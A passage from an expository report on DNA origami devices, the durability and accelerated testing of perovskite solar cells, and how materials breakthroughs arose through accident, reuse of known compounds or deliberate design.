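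### Containers, a motor and a ruler

In 2012 Shawn Douglas, Ido Bachelet and George Church at Harvard made a hinged barrel of DNA, 35 nanometres wide and 45 long, that could carry antibody fragments. Two locks held it shut. One strand of each lock was an *aptamer*, a piece of DNA that binds to a particular protein. When the aptamer bound to its protein on the surface of a cell, it separated from its partner strand and the lock opened. The barrel opened only if both locks did, which made it a logical AND gate. The researchers tested it on cells in culture, where it delivered the fragments to the cell types whose proteins matched the locks.

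A Chinese and American team tested a similar idea in mice in 2018. They attached thrombin, an enzyme that clots blood, to a DNA sheet 90 by 60 nanometres and rolled the sheet into a tube. The tube's fasteners opened on contact with a protein found on the blood vessels of tumours, and the thrombin then blocked the tumour's blood supply. In mice with melanoma, median survival rose from 20.5 to 45 days, and the tumours disappeared in three of the eight treated animals. The team saw no dangerous clotting elsewhere in the mice or in miniature pigs. These are good results for such a complicated object, but they come from a small group of mice.

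Dietz's group built a rotary motor in 2022. A DNA arm sits on a triangular base with obstacles that let the arm turn more easily one way than the other, so the motor is a ratchet, like the chemical motors. An alternating electric field powers it. The motor reached 250 turns a minute and a torque of 10 piconewton-nanometres. At that torque, a full turn would do 63 piconewton-nanometres of work, about 15 times the typical thermal energy. The motor can wind up a tiny DNA spring, but no one has found a practical use for it.

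The ruler is a much simpler device, an origami rod or sheet with fluorescent dyes at known distances, often a few tens of nanometres apart. Buyers can use it to check whether a microscope resolves such distances as advertised. Philip Tinnefeld and his colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2009, and the German company GATTAquant has sold rulers since about 2014.

| Use | Concept | Demonstration | Useful device | Reliable product |
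|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals that hold large molecules for X-ray study | 1982 | 2025, with an arm of DNA as the guest | None | None |
| Origami rulers for microscopes | About 2006 | 2009 | About 2012 | About 2014 |
| Origami drug containers | By 2009 | 2012, in cell culture | None in patients | None |

Eight years from concept to product is fast compared with most of the other cases. The ruler suits origami because it has three advantages that a drug carrier lacks. A microscope slide needs only a minute amount of DNA, the structures lie still in a fluid chosen to preserve them, and the user can ignore the badly folded ones.

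### Vaccine carriers and human trials

Many vaccines display pieces of a virus on a protein particle, and part of the immune response targets the particle instead of the virus. Researchers at Scripps Research and MIT replaced the protein particle with a DNA one carrying 60 copies of an HIV protein. In mice given the DNA version, nearly 60% of the antibody-producing cells maturing in lymph tissue recognised the HIV protein, compared with about 20% for a protein particle, according to Technology Networks' *HIV Vaccine Study Shows Power of DNA-Based Scaffolding* (2026). The mice carried human antibody genes, but John Moore, an HIV researcher outside the team, cautioned in Live Science's *'DNA origami' could be key for making an effective HIV vaccine* that the effect may be weaker in people.

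Shih's group has developed an origami vaccine called DoriVac, which also carries short strands that alert the immune system. The vaccine's developers report in SciTechDaily's *Beyond mRNA* that a version for the COVID-19 virus activated human immune cells about as strongly as an mRNA vaccine did, in tests on a chip that imitates a human lymph node.

No origami drug or vaccine appears to have entered human trials by October 2026. The Wyss Institute's *DoriVac* page lists preclinical results in mice with several kinds of tumour. DoriNano, a company profiled in SynBioBeta's *From Origami to Synthetic Biology* (2025), is trying to take DNA origami to the clinic. Baoquan Ding, who worked on the thrombin tube, has since made an origami cancer vaccine. He told Drug Discovery News in *Origami vaccines fold up to fight cancer* that the technology was "still in an early stage", with tests in monkeys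 or other primates still to come. The protein version of the HIV vaccine, by contrast, is already in trials.

### Cost, yield and survival in the body

Staples account for most of the material cost of origami at laboratory scale. *Biotechnological mass production of DNA origami* (2017), from Dietz's group, describes a way to make them in bacteria. The group joined the staples into one long virus strand, with pieces of DNA between them that cut themselves when zinc is present. The bacteria copy the strand, and adding zinc releases the staples.

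Nano Magazine's *DNA origami hits the big time* (2017) reported that a two-litre vessel produced 163 milligrams of a nanorod. It also reported the team's estimate that a contract manufacturer could make origami for 18 cents a milligram, at least 1,000 times less than by the usual methods. The university's announcement, *DNA origami surpasses important thresholds* (2017), said the team had made several grams of four different objects and that a cubic metre was "within grasp". At the same yield, a cubic metre would produce about 80 grams. At $180 a gram, origami would be cheap enough for a vaccine but far too expensive for a bulk material.

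Chemical synthesis has nevertheless remained the easier route for new drug carriers, and Isinelli and colleagues were still buying their staples eight years later. Bacteria need a new virus strand for each design, which is practical for a finished product but not for a laboratory that tries a new shape every month. They also can't attach the dyes, drugs and modified letters that many carriers need. Isinelli and colleagues cut the cost of staples by up to 80% by recovering the unused ones, topping them up and reusing them as many as 11 times. For scaffolds, the bacterial route is standard and still improving. *Bioproduction of ∼10 knt single-stranded DNA for constructing large DNA origami structures* reports a yield of long single-stranded DNA about ten times that of earlier methods.

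Even in a well-folded batch, the structures vary in how many attachments they carry. According to Isinelli and colleagues, a given attachment at one end of a staple has a roughly 50 to 95% chance of being present when staples are in tenfold excess. A carrier designed with 60 such attachments would therefore have between 30 and 57 on average. This variation hardly matters for a ruler, but a regulator will want to know how much drug is in each dose.

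Blood can damage DNA origami structures. Origami folds in about 12 millimolar magnesium, but blood plasma has less than 1 millimolar, so some shapes loosen. Enzymes in the blood also cut DNA, often within hours. In 2017, Shih's group reported that a coating of short protein chains joined to a polymer made origami up to 1,000 times more resistant to these enzymes, but the coating has to leave the working parts exposed.

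Until recently it was also difficult to tell whether a structure was still intact after injection, because ordinary DNA tests also detect fragments. In *Resolving DNA origami structural integrity and pharmacokinetics in vivo*, Wang, Rocamonde-Lago and colleagues (2026) describe a test that needs only a microlitre of blood, with a detection limit that works out at about six structures in that volume. They say the lack of such a test "prevents" medical use. That seems too strong given the other obstacles, but a company would find it very hard to choose a dose without one.

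The immune response depends on which part of the immune system encounters the DNA. The HIV study relied on the fact that antibody-producing cells largely do not respond to DNA. Other immune cells react to certain short sequences, common in bacteria, as a sign of infection, and DoriVac deliberately includes such sequences. The reaction helps a vaccine but could cause harmful inflammation with a drug taken weekly. The thrombin tube caused no obvious immune reaction in mice or pigs, but that does not show how people would respond to years of repeated doses.

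Speed is a problem mainly for DNA machines. Most of them change position when a new strand pairs with part of the device and pushes another strand off, which can take seconds to hours. A few minutes is fast enough for opening a drug container, but too slow for a machine that has to repeat a movement thousands of times. In 2018 another Munich group, led by Friedrich Simmel, used an electric field to swing a DNA arm between positions in milliseconds. The field acts on every arm in the chamber, so they all swing the same way at once.

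## Perovskite solar cells and the problem of durability

A solar panel has to survive decades of sun, rain and frost. Silicon panels usually come with a warranty of 25 to 30 years, according to Ecoblog's *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (2026). Solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals, now turn 28% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. They reached that efficiency within 17 years of the first published cell, while silicon took about 70. But no perovskite cell has been outdoors for nearly 25 years, and no quick test can reliably show whether one would last that long.

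| Technology | First synthesis | Concept | Demonstration | Useful device | Reliable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskite alone | 1978 | 2006–09 | 2009 | About 2022 | Too recent to judge |
| Perovskite on silicon | 1978 | About 2013 | 2014–15 | 2024 | Too recent to judge |

### Why defects do little harm

A perovskite is any crystal with the same arrangement of atoms as the mineral perovskite, calcium titanate. In methylammonium lead iodide, the compound that started the field, six iodide ions surround each lead ion. These clusters join at their corners to form a framework, and a small organic ion, methylammonium, fills each gap. Chemists can replace any of the three ions, for example methylammonium with caesium, lead with tin, or iodide with bromide.

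In a solar cell, light gives an electron enough energy to cross the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have. The electron leaves behind a *hole*, which behaves like a positive charge. The cell delivers current if the electron and hole reach opposite contacts before they meet and lose their energy. The band gap of methylammonium lead iodide is about 1.6 electronvolts, which suits sunlight fairly well. A film half a micrometre thick absorbs most of the light it can use, while silicon wafers are usually more than 100 micrometres thick.

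Chemists can make the film by spreading a solution on glass and drying it at about 100°C, which leaves many missing and misplaced atoms. In most semiconductors, such defects create energy levels in the middle of the band gap that trap electrons and holes, which then recombine. In lead iodide perovskites, the electrons just below the gap occupy states that weaken the bonds between lead and iodine. Removing an atom removes this weakening effect, so the leftover level tends to lie near the edge of the gap, where charges can easily escape from it. Physicists call this *defect tolerance*. They worked out most of the explanation after the cells were already performing well.

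The crystal's bonds are weak, so its ions move even at room temperature. This movement causes several of the faults that shorten a perovskite solar cell's life.

### From Weber's crystals to the 2026 records

Dieter Weber made lead halide perovskites in Stuttgart in 1978. He described the bromide and iodide as intensely coloured but reported no significant electronic conductivity, according to Cheetham and colleagues. Both later proved to be semiconductors, and David Mitzi's group at IBM explored tin versions for thin-film electronics. In 2009, after a dormant period of 31 years, Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Japan used the lead compounds to absorb light in a solar cell, and the iodide gave an efficiency of 3.8%. The group had described an earlier cell at a conference in 2006, which would shorten the dormant period to 28 years.

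By the late 1990s, published research had shown that the iodide absorbed light strongly, conducted electricity and was easy to make. Trying it in a solar cell would have been cheap. But the crystals break down in water, a drawback for rooftop panels, and nobody had calculated that their defects would do so little harm. Like lithium cobalt oxide, the compound was available long before anyone recognized its best use.

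Miyasaka's cell contained a liquid electrolyte that dissolved the perovskite, so it failed within minutes. By 2012 other groups had replaced the liquid with a solid organic layer. Their cells reached about 10% efficiency and survived for weeks in storage.

The record efficiency for a single perovskite cell in 2026 is 28.0%, held by Hainan University (pv magazine, *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, 2026). That is close to the 28.29% record for silicon (Bellini, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, 2026). But the Hainan cell is only about two millimetres across, and larger devices are less efficient because it is hard to coat a big sheet without flaws. A perovskite module of 810 square centimetres reached 24.0% (pv magazine, *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficiency for meter scale perovskite solar modules*, 2026), and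 one of 2.81 square metres reached 19.6% (pv magazine, *UtmoLight, UNSW achieve 19.6% efficiency for 2.81 m² perovskite solar module*, 2026). The best silicon module, at 1.9 square metres, reaches 26.4%.

This drop may matter commercially, since Spurgeon and colleagues find that technologies with a large gap between laboratory and factory performance tend to have small market shares. Cadmium telluride panels sell well because they perform nearly as well as the best cells made from that material, even though those cells are far from their theoretical limit. Sales could also narrow the gap by paying for better panels.

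In a *tandem*, a perovskite cell sits on top of a silicon one. The perovskite absorbs visible light, which carries more energy per photon, and lets infrared through to the silicon. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* gives the theoretical efficiency limit as 33.7% for a cell with one absorbing material and up to 43% for this kind of tandem. The Chinese company LONGi set a record of 35.5% in July 2026, up from 33.9% in November 2023, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. Tandems also lose less efficiency when made larger, and LONGi's 1.7-square-metre module reaches 29.4%.

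### How the cells fail

| Cause | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture | Water breaks the crystal down, leaving yellow lead iodide | Glass on both sides and a sealed edge |
| Heat | Methylammonium decomposes and escapes as gas | Formamidinium and caesium instead |
| Light | Iodide and bromide move into separate regions | Less bromide, or additives that hold the ions back |
| Reverse bias | Other cells force current backwards through a shaded one | Diodes, sturdier contacts, or silicon in series |
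| Contact reactions | Iodine corrodes the metal electrode, and metal enters the perovskite | Barrier layers, or carbon electrodes |

Moisture is probably the easiest of these to deal with. In June 2026, Oxford PV, an Oxford University spin-off, and the German institute Fraunhofer ISE unveiled a tandem module with two sheets of glass and an edge seal (Willis, 2026, *Oxford PV and Fraunhofer ISE combine technologies in new perovskite-silicon tandem module*). A good seal also slows heat damage by trapping the gases that the decomposing crystal gives off, but it does nothing about reactions between the layers inside the glass.

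Replacing methylammonium with formamidinium makes the material more resistant to heat. But formamidinium is slightly too large for the framework, and at room temperature its lead iodide tends to turn into a yellow form that absorbs little light. Adding some caesium, a smaller ion, helps keep the useful black form.

Tandems need some bromide because it widens the perovskite's band gap. But under strong light, iodide-rich regions with a narrower gap form. Charges collect there, which lowers the voltage. A Stanford group reported this in 2014. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes an additive from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that slows the clumping of bromide while the film forms. Light then converts the additive into a second compound, which settles at the boundaries between crystal grains and hinders the movement of ions. The team combined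 the film with an organic cell in a tandem, and the tandem kept 90% of its efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. Over 25 years, a panel in a sunny place receives the equivalent of about 45,000 hours of full sunlight, 72 times the length of that test.

Ions that separate under light often mix again in the dark, so some cells recover overnight. Others deteriorate faster when the light goes on and off than when it stays on. Tests under constant light can therefore underestimate or overestimate how long a cell will last in use.

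Partial shading can permanently damage a perovskite panel. The cells are connected in series, so the same current must pass through all of them. If a leaf shades one cell, the others force current through it and reverse the voltage across it, a condition called reverse bias. A typical silicon cell withstands ten volts or more of reverse bias, but many perovskite cells break down at a few volts. Silicon panels limit the reverse voltage with a bypass diode for every 20 or so cells, but this would still leave too much voltage across a perovskite cell. In a perovskite-silicon tandem with both cells in series, the silicon takes most of the reverse voltage and protects the perovskite, so panels made only of perovskite are more vulnerable.

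Some of these faults were foreseeable, because chemists have long known that iodine attacks silver and that methylammonium salts decompose when heated. The separation of iodide and bromide was much harder to predict, and researchers had to shine light on a mixed film to discover it.

### Fitting 25 years into a shorter test

*Accelerated ageing* means testing under harsher conditions than normal use in order to infer a long lifetime from a short test. Engineers most often raise the temperature. Since the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier and the temperature, dividing the speed in the test by the speed in use gives

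AF = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_test)]

AF is the acceleration factor, *E* is the energy barrier for the reaction that degrades the cell, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Temperatures are in kelvin.

Suppose that *E* is 0.6 electronvolts, the panel works at 40°C (313 K) and the test runs at 85°C (358 K). The second bracket, 1/313 − 1/358, is then 0.000401. Dividing this by *k* gives 4.66, multiplying by *E* gives 2.79, and exp(2.79) is about 16. A month of testing therefore simulates about 16 months of use, so simulating 25 years takes a little over 18 months. Battery makers face a similar wait when they test cells over thousands of cycles.

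The answer is very sensitive to *E*:

| *E*, electronvolts | Acceleration factor | Test needed for 25 years | What 18 months of testing would represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 47 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 29 months | 16 years |
| 0.6 | 16 | 18 months | 25 years |
| 0.7 | 26 | 12 months | 40 years |

A company that assumes the activation energy for degradation is 0.6 eV when it is really 0.4 eV could sell panels as lasting 25 years when its test simulated only ten years of use.

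Engineers estimate the energy barrier, *E*, by testing cells at two or more temperatures. If *E* is 0.6 eV, a cell should last 3.2 times as long at 65°C as at 85°C. If scatter between samples makes that ratio look 20% larger, the estimate of *E* rises to about 0.7 eV. Extrapolating to 40°C increases the error, making the predicted lifetime 56% too long. Testing at 50°C as well would help, but those samples could take years to fail.

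A panel also doesn't stay at 40°C. If it spends half its time at 20°C and half at 60°C, the average is still 40°C, but with *E* at 0.6 it ages twice as fast as it would at a constant 40°C, because the hot hours add far more damage than the cool hours prevent. The 18-month test would then have to run for three years.

The formula works only if the same reaction destroys the cell at both temperatures, and its prediction can otherwise be badly wrong. For example, if a reaction with a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts destroys the cell after 1,000 hours at 85°C, the acceleration factor is 267 and the formula predicts a life of about 30 years at 40°C. But the cell could also undergo a second process, with a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, that would take 10,000 hours to destroy it at 85°C. The test would miss this process because the first reaction destroys the cell ten times sooner. Cooling to 40°C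 slows the second process only fourfold, so the panel would fail in under five years.

High temperatures can also ruin a cell that would have lasted at lower ones. Methylammonium lead iodide changes its crystal structure at about 54°C, so a test at 85°C uses a slightly different crystal from a test at 40°C. The plastics and organic layers around the perovskite may also soften. Researchers therefore have to open failed cells and check that the damage looks the same as in cells that failed under milder conditions, but they have few old perovskite panels from the field for comparison.

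### What certification and outdoor tests have shown

The main international test for solar panels, IEC 61215, grew out of decades of experience with silicon. It includes 1,000 hours in the dark at 85°C and 85% humidity, 200 cycles between −40 and 85°C, and tests for hail and shading. Passing shows that a design is unlikely to fail early from the faults those tests provoke. If heat were the only stress and the activation energy were 0.6 eV, the 1,000 hours would represent less than two years at 40°C. The humidity further speeds up faults that involve water. But a test in the dark cannot show whether light will separate iodide from bromide in perovskites that contain both.

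Fan Bin, founder of the Chinese manufacturer GCL Optoelectronics, says in pv magazine's *Why AI matters for scaling perovskite solar modules* (2026) that the company's modules pass the standard at three times the required duration, which by the same arithmetic is between five and six years. He still calls stability the main remaining challenge, because the factory makes a module every ten seconds and they do not all perform equally well. Even if ten sampled modules all pass, as many as a quarter of all the modules could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level.

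GCL's laboratory in Singapore can make and measure about 1,800 one-inch cells a day, and it uses AI models to learn from the results. This should help find better recipes, but a recipe's lifetime takes longer to measure than its efficiency, which is known the same day.

Even efficiency is hard to measure, because ions in the cell move while the instrument changes the voltage, so the reading can depend on how fast and in which direction the voltage changes. *China sets first national perovskite solar testing standard* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports new rules, issued in September, that should make these measurements easier to compare. A common method will make it clearer how much efficiency a panel has lost, though it will not establish how long the panel lasts.

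Outdoor tests are scarce and mostly short. In 2023 a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia reported that a sealed tandem cell lost about 20% of its efficiency in a year on the Red Sea coast. That is about 40 times the loss of a silicon panel, which is typically around half a percent a year. The site was hot and humid and the technology has improved since, so a current panel might do better in a mild climate.

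ChinaTechNews' *China's Perovskite Solar Farm Outperforms Silicon System in Industrial Test* (2026) is more recent and much more favourable. It reports that a panel from a team led by Nanjing University surpassed silicon in efficiency and stability. The panel's efficiency was 22%, well below that of the best silicon panels, so the comparison must have used a weaker silicon system or some other measure of output. The stability claim is weak evidence of durability because ChinaTechNews doesn't report how long the test lasted or how much the panel degraded.

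Better evidence may come from a one-megawatt plant at Lianyungang on China's east coast, which has been fully operational since late February 2026. pv magazine's *Ground-mounted perovskite solar module testing field goes online in China* (2026) reports that the plant's main purpose is to measure how large perovskite modules age in humid, salty and dusty air. At 140 watts per module, the plant would need roughly 7,000 modules, enough to measure both the average loss of output and how much it varies between modules. The operators plan to share the data with manufacturers and research institutes. They will need several years of data because perovskite output changes with the seasons, and a seasonal dip can look like ageing in data from only a few months.

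### What was on sale in late 2026

Chinese companies began selling panels made only of perovskite in about 2022. Oxford PV shipped its first commercial tandem panels in September 2024, for a US solar farm, according to *Perovskite panels headed to US solar farm* (2024). The panels came from its Brandenburg factory, and the company claimed they were 24.5% efficient and produced up to 20% more energy than a standard silicon panel, as TaiyangNews reported in *Oxford PV has started commercial delivery of its tandem solar modules*. In June 2026 Willis still described the factory as a pilot operation.

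Silicon has meanwhile kept improving. In 2026, LONGi launched an ordinary silicon panel with an efficiency of 25.2%, higher than that of Oxford PV's tandem from two years earlier. The prototypes Oxford PV made with Fraunhofer ISE reach 25.6%, only 0.4 percentage points more than LONGi's panel, and their lifetime is much less certain. LONGi's 29.4% tandem module would offer a much larger advantage, but the company has given no precise schedule for selling tandems, according to Ecoblog.

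GCL is the furthest along in volume production. Its new production line has an initial capacity of 500 megawatts a year, and Nair (2026), in *China Solar PV News Snippets*, reports that a module had gone through the whole process by September. In June, UtmoLight, another Chinese producer, launched a strengthened 2.81-square-metre panel for harsh conditions, according to pv magazine's *UtmoLight launches new perovskite solar module series* (2026).

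Buyers of solar farms generally expect a warranty like those on silicon panels. A perovskite company can offer one, but it would be a promise to pay for failures that relies on accelerated tests and on the company staying in business. In late 2026, the oldest commercial perovskite panels had been outdoors for about four years. According to Ecoblog, no manufacturer has independent long-term data showing that a commercial tandem will last as long as silicon.

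The way a tandem is wired affects how much a buyer loses if the perovskite fails. Most manufacturers put the perovskite directly on the silicon, with the two cells in series, so a failing perovskite layer also limits the current from the silicon. GCL makes its perovskite module on a separate sheet of glass with its own pair of terminals. This requires extra glass and wiring, but if the perovskite wears out after ten years, the silicon behind it can keep producing electricity from the light that still gets through.

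## Accident, reuse and deliberate design as origins

Lead halide perovskites had been known for about 30 years before anyone used them in a solar cell, and lithium cobalt oxide for 22 years before anyone used it in a battery. Cheetham and colleagues think most breakthroughs in materials come from finding new uses for known compounds, as in these two cases. The other two routes they describe are accident and design from principles that earlier work had established.

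Their own examples show that design is not negligible. Besides the zeolite ZSM-5, they mention tetrathiafulvalene, which chemists designed for its electrical properties and which led to the first organic metal. Bayer designed PEDOT, a plastic, to conduct electricity and prevent static. Its most important use now, in transparent conducting films for electronics, came later.

Cheetham and colleagues chose these cases for their importance and did not sample from a list of all breakthroughs, so "most" is an expert judgement, not a count. Their timelines cover only materials whose impact came late, so they can't show how long a typical compound takes to have an impact. They also argue that funders should support chemists who make new compounds out of curiosity, which would benefit synthetic chemists like themselves.

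The selection shows that reuse matters in fields as different as batteries and plastics, but it provides little evidence of how likely a known or a designed compound is to succeed. Chemists have described hundreds of thousands of compounds and crystal structures, and few have led to a breakthrough. If one in 10,000 of 300,000 known compounds led to a breakthrough, and one in 100 of 1,000 designed compounds did, reuse would supply 30 breakthroughs and design ten, although a designed compound would be 100 times as likely to succeed.

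### Three accidents, and Teflon

Marcellin Berthelot saw an impure black form of polyacetylene in 1866, and Giulio Natta made a pure crystalline powder in the 1950s. Pellets of Natta's powder conducted electricity about a hundred million times better than an ordinary plastic but were still poor conductors.

In 1967 Hideki Shirakawa was studying how acetylene molecules link together. Hyung Chick Pyun, a visiting chemist in the Tokyo laboratory, followed Shirakawa's recipe but used about a thousand times too much catalyst, apparently because he confused millimoles with moles. The reaction produced pieces of shiny film on the liquid instead of powder. Shirakawa worked out what had caused the film and spent several years learning to make it well.

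The next step also involved some luck. In the mid-1970s the American chemist Alan MacDiarmid gave a talk in Tokyo about a conducting polymer of sulfur and nitrogen. Afterwards Shirakawa showed him the silvery film, and MacDiarmid invited him to Pennsylvania. There they and the physicist Alan Heeger treated the film with iodine, and in 1977 they reported that this had raised its conductivity by a factor of millions. Cheetham and colleagues count polyacetylene as reuse because the compound was old, but the form that made it famous was first produced by accident.

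The cancer drug cisplatin came from an experiment on electricity. Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, thought the structure that separates chromosomes in a dividing cell looked like iron filings around a magnet. In the early 1960s he tested whether an electric field would affect cell division. His group passed an alternating current through a culture of bacteria, using platinum electrodes because platinum is supposed to be inert. The bacteria stopped dividing but kept growing, into filaments up to 300 times their normal length.

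Rosenberg's group changed the conditions one at a time and found that liquid through which current had already passed had the same effect with the power off, so the electric field was not the cause. A little platinum had dissolved and reacted with ammonium chloride in the liquid. One of the active products was cisplatin, which Michele Peyrone had first made in 1844. Rosenberg reasoned that a substance that stops bacteria dividing might also stop tumours. His group tested it successfully in mice in 1968, and the FDA approved it ten years later.

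Karl Ziegler's group in Mülheim, Germany, was trying to grow long hydrocarbon chains by adding ethylene to aluminium compounds. In one experiment, Erhard Holzkamp instead got butene, which is only two ethylene units long. The group found that nickel from the reactor's steel wall was cutting the chains short. Ziegler then had his students test other metals for a similar effect, rather than just keeping nickel out. Zirconium did the opposite and gave long chains. In October 1953, titanium worked so well that ethylene turned into polyethylene in a glass jar at ordinary pressure, whereas the existing industrial process needed more than a thousand atmospheres. Shirakawa's recipe, which also led to an accidental discovery, used a catalyst of Ziegler's type.

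Teflon required less investigation. After Roy Plunkett found the white solid in his gas cylinder, he had to recognise that the gas had polymerised and notice that hardly anything would dissolve or attack the solid. The gas itself seems never to have led to a commercial refrigerant.

Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorts accidents by whether the researcher was working on a definite problem and what the result solved.

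| Type | What the researcher was doing | What the result solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Working on a definite problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Ziegler's catalyst |
| Walpolian | Working on a definite problem | A different problem | Cisplatin |
| Bushian | Exploring, with no definite problem | A problem that already existed | Saccharin, from a chemist who noticed a sweet taste on his hands |
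| Stephanian | Exploring, with no definite problem | A problem that arose or became apparent later | Safety glass, from a dropped flask whose pieces stayed together |

Polyacetylene film and Teflon don't fit this scheme well. Shirakawa and Plunkett were each trying to solve a specific problem, but each found something nobody yet had a use for, and the table has no row for that combination. Yaqub acknowledges that the boundaries are hard to draw in practice.

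Yaqub started from 118 examples, gathered with the help of the sociologist Robert Merton's archive, and required only that they be plausible. Merton suspected that many such stories were exaggerated or legendary. Yaqub's scheme helps separate kinds of accident, but the examples can't show how common each kind is.

Many of the stories begin with a spill, a contaminated dish or a faulty instrument. The biologist Salvador Luria thought that slightly untidy experiments were often useful, if the experimenter knew where the untidiness was and could trace a surprise back to it. Shirakawa, Rosenberg and Ziegler all traced their surprises this way, because each had a set-up simple enough to check one part at a time.

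### Counting where drugs came from

Researchers have counted the origins of some drugs, though these counts don't measure accident directly. In *target-based* discovery, researchers choose a protein and look for a molecule that acts on it. In *phenotypic* discovery, they look for a useful effect in cells, animals or patients without first choosing a protein. Two analyses, published in 2011 and 2014, traced the origins of *first-in-class* drugs, which work in a way that no earlier approved drug did. Their headline results conflict. The table presents both on a roughly comparable basis.

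| Origin of first-in-class drugs | FDA approvals, 1999–2008 | FDA approvals, 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules, from a chosen target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules, without a chosen target | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics (antibodies and other proteins) | 25 | 34 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, credit the 2011 result, which surprised many people, with reviving phenotypic methods. The 2014 analysis had a very different result, with 78 target-based drugs and only eight from phenotypic screening. The results differ partly because the teams defined their categories differently. The 2014 team counted 33 of the biologics as target-based, while the 2011 team had put biologics in their own category. The 2014 team also reserved "phenotypic screening" for tests of large numbers of mostly random compounds. It put another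 25 drugs in a separate group because they began with a substance with known effects, such as a plant extract.

If we set those definitions aside, target-based methods still lead by 45 to 32 in the longer period, and much of that lead comes from the extra years. The median first-in-class drug took 22 years to get from the first publication of its target, concept or compound type to approval. The main tools of target-based work, such as gene cloning and high-speed screening, matured between about 1985 and 2000, so work on many drugs approved by 2008 had begun without them.

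The teams must also have disagreed about individual drugs. At least seven of the 32 small molecules found without a target were approved after 2008, which leaves at most 25 for the decade in which the first team counted 28.

Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and attributed only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs to target-based assays, a much lower share than in the two earlier counts. Many of these drugs date from before such assays were common, so the figure isn't comparable with the other two. The 2011 team found that target-based methods had supplied about half of the "follower" drugs (those that work in the same way as an earlier drug) approved from 1999 to 2008. Sadri's low figure therefore probably reflects older drugs, a stricter definition, or both.

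Phenotypic discovery is often deliberate. Vincent and colleagues point out that the drugs they list from screens on cells all came from planned work, whereas unexpected effects in patients led to new uses for drugs such as sildenafil (Viagra). A drug can also be target-based without anyone having designed its molecule. Of the 45 target-based small molecules in the 2014 analysis, 21 came from screening, 18 from known compounds, such as relatives of molecules that already acted on the target, and only six from rational design. These counts support the view that successful design from principles is unusual, at least for the molecules themselves.

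### Whether design could have got there

A discovery made by accident might also have been made in another way. Theorists had already predicted some of the things that were later found by accident, such as the cage of 60 carbon atoms. Yaqub gives two more examples from astronomy. Theorists predicted pulsars three decades before anyone saw one, and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang two decades before its discovery. In both cases the observers did not know about the prediction.

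Ziegler's catalyst had close rivals. In 1943 Max Fischer of BASF applied for a patent on making polyethylene with aluminium, aluminium chloride and titanium tetrachloride. By the early 1950s Phillips Petroleum and Standard Oil of Indiana had found their own catalysts that worked at fairly low pressure. Industry would therefore probably have had low-pressure polyethylene within a few years even without the nickel. But these chemists also relied heavily on experiment, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have found such a catalyst by calculation.

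Cisplatin is a stronger argument for the limits of design, because better prediction would probably not have led to it sooner. In 1965 no theory gave chemists a reason to pick platinum in particular as a cancer treatment. A chemist might have noticed that cisplatin, like the nitrogen mustards already used against cancer, has two chlorine atoms that come off easily, and guessed that it would attack DNA in a similar way. That comparison is much easier to make in hindsight. Screening would not have required this insight. The US National Cancer Institute had been testing large numbers of compounds on tumours in mice since the 1950s. Including a few dozen metal compounds would have added little to the cost and could have found cisplatin sooner.

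### What a long dormant period shows

A compound can't be put to use until somebody needs it, instruments can detect the relevant property, and the other parts of the device exist. Reading the literature more carefully therefore could not have prevented all of the delay. The last column below estimates how long each compound went unused after all three conditions were met.

| Compound | Dormant period | Last major piece to arrive | Years a better reader might have saved |
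|---|---|---|---|
| Cisplatin | 1844–1968 | Large-scale drug tests on tumours in mice, about 1955 | 13 |
| Polyacetylene | 1958–77 | Evidence that a plastic containing iodine could conduct, 1963 | 14 |
| Lithium cobalt oxide | 1958–80 | Rechargeable cells that insert lithium into a crystal, 1972 | 8 |
| Titanium niobium oxide | Early 1950s–2011 | A market for lithium-ion batteries, 1991 | 20 |
| Lead iodide perovskite | 1978–2009 | Published evidence of its electrical and optical properties, late 1990s | About 10 |
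| Bismuth telluride | 1939–2009 | Theory of topological insulators, about 2005 | 4 |

These dormant periods add up to about 320 years, and a better reader might have saved about 70 of them. The date for the last piece is debatable in most rows. For polyacetylene it is 1963, when Donald Weiss and his colleagues in Australia reported that another plastic, polypyrrole, conducted fairly well when it contained iodine.

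Cheetham and colleagues say polyacetylene's electrical properties were hard to study because it was a powder. By that account, the last missing piece was Shirakawa's film, and the delay after it was no more than ten years. But in 1968 two American chemists found that exposing pressed pellets of the powder to certain gases lowered their resistance considerably. The film made the effect much larger and easier to measure, but there was already a strong hint of it in the pellet results.

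Finding a molecule's use sooner would not always have brought a product sooner by the same amount. Polyacetylene mainly led chemists to look for more stable conducting plastics. Cisplatin damaged patients' kidneys so badly in early trials that doctors had to learn to protect the kidneys by giving large amounts of fluid.

Even 70 years is generous, because it assumes that the reader would have picked the right compound out of all those in the literature. Planned searches through known drugs partially test how easy that is. Vincent and colleagues found a lack of approved new uses from planned screens of compounds already tried in people, while chance observations in the clinic had produced several. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that good uses are easy to find, since companies often have little to gain from trials of a drug whose patent is running out. Screens also detect only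 the effects that their designers decide to measure, whereas a patient taking minoxidil for high blood pressure will notice new hair without being asked about it.

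## What the years were spent on

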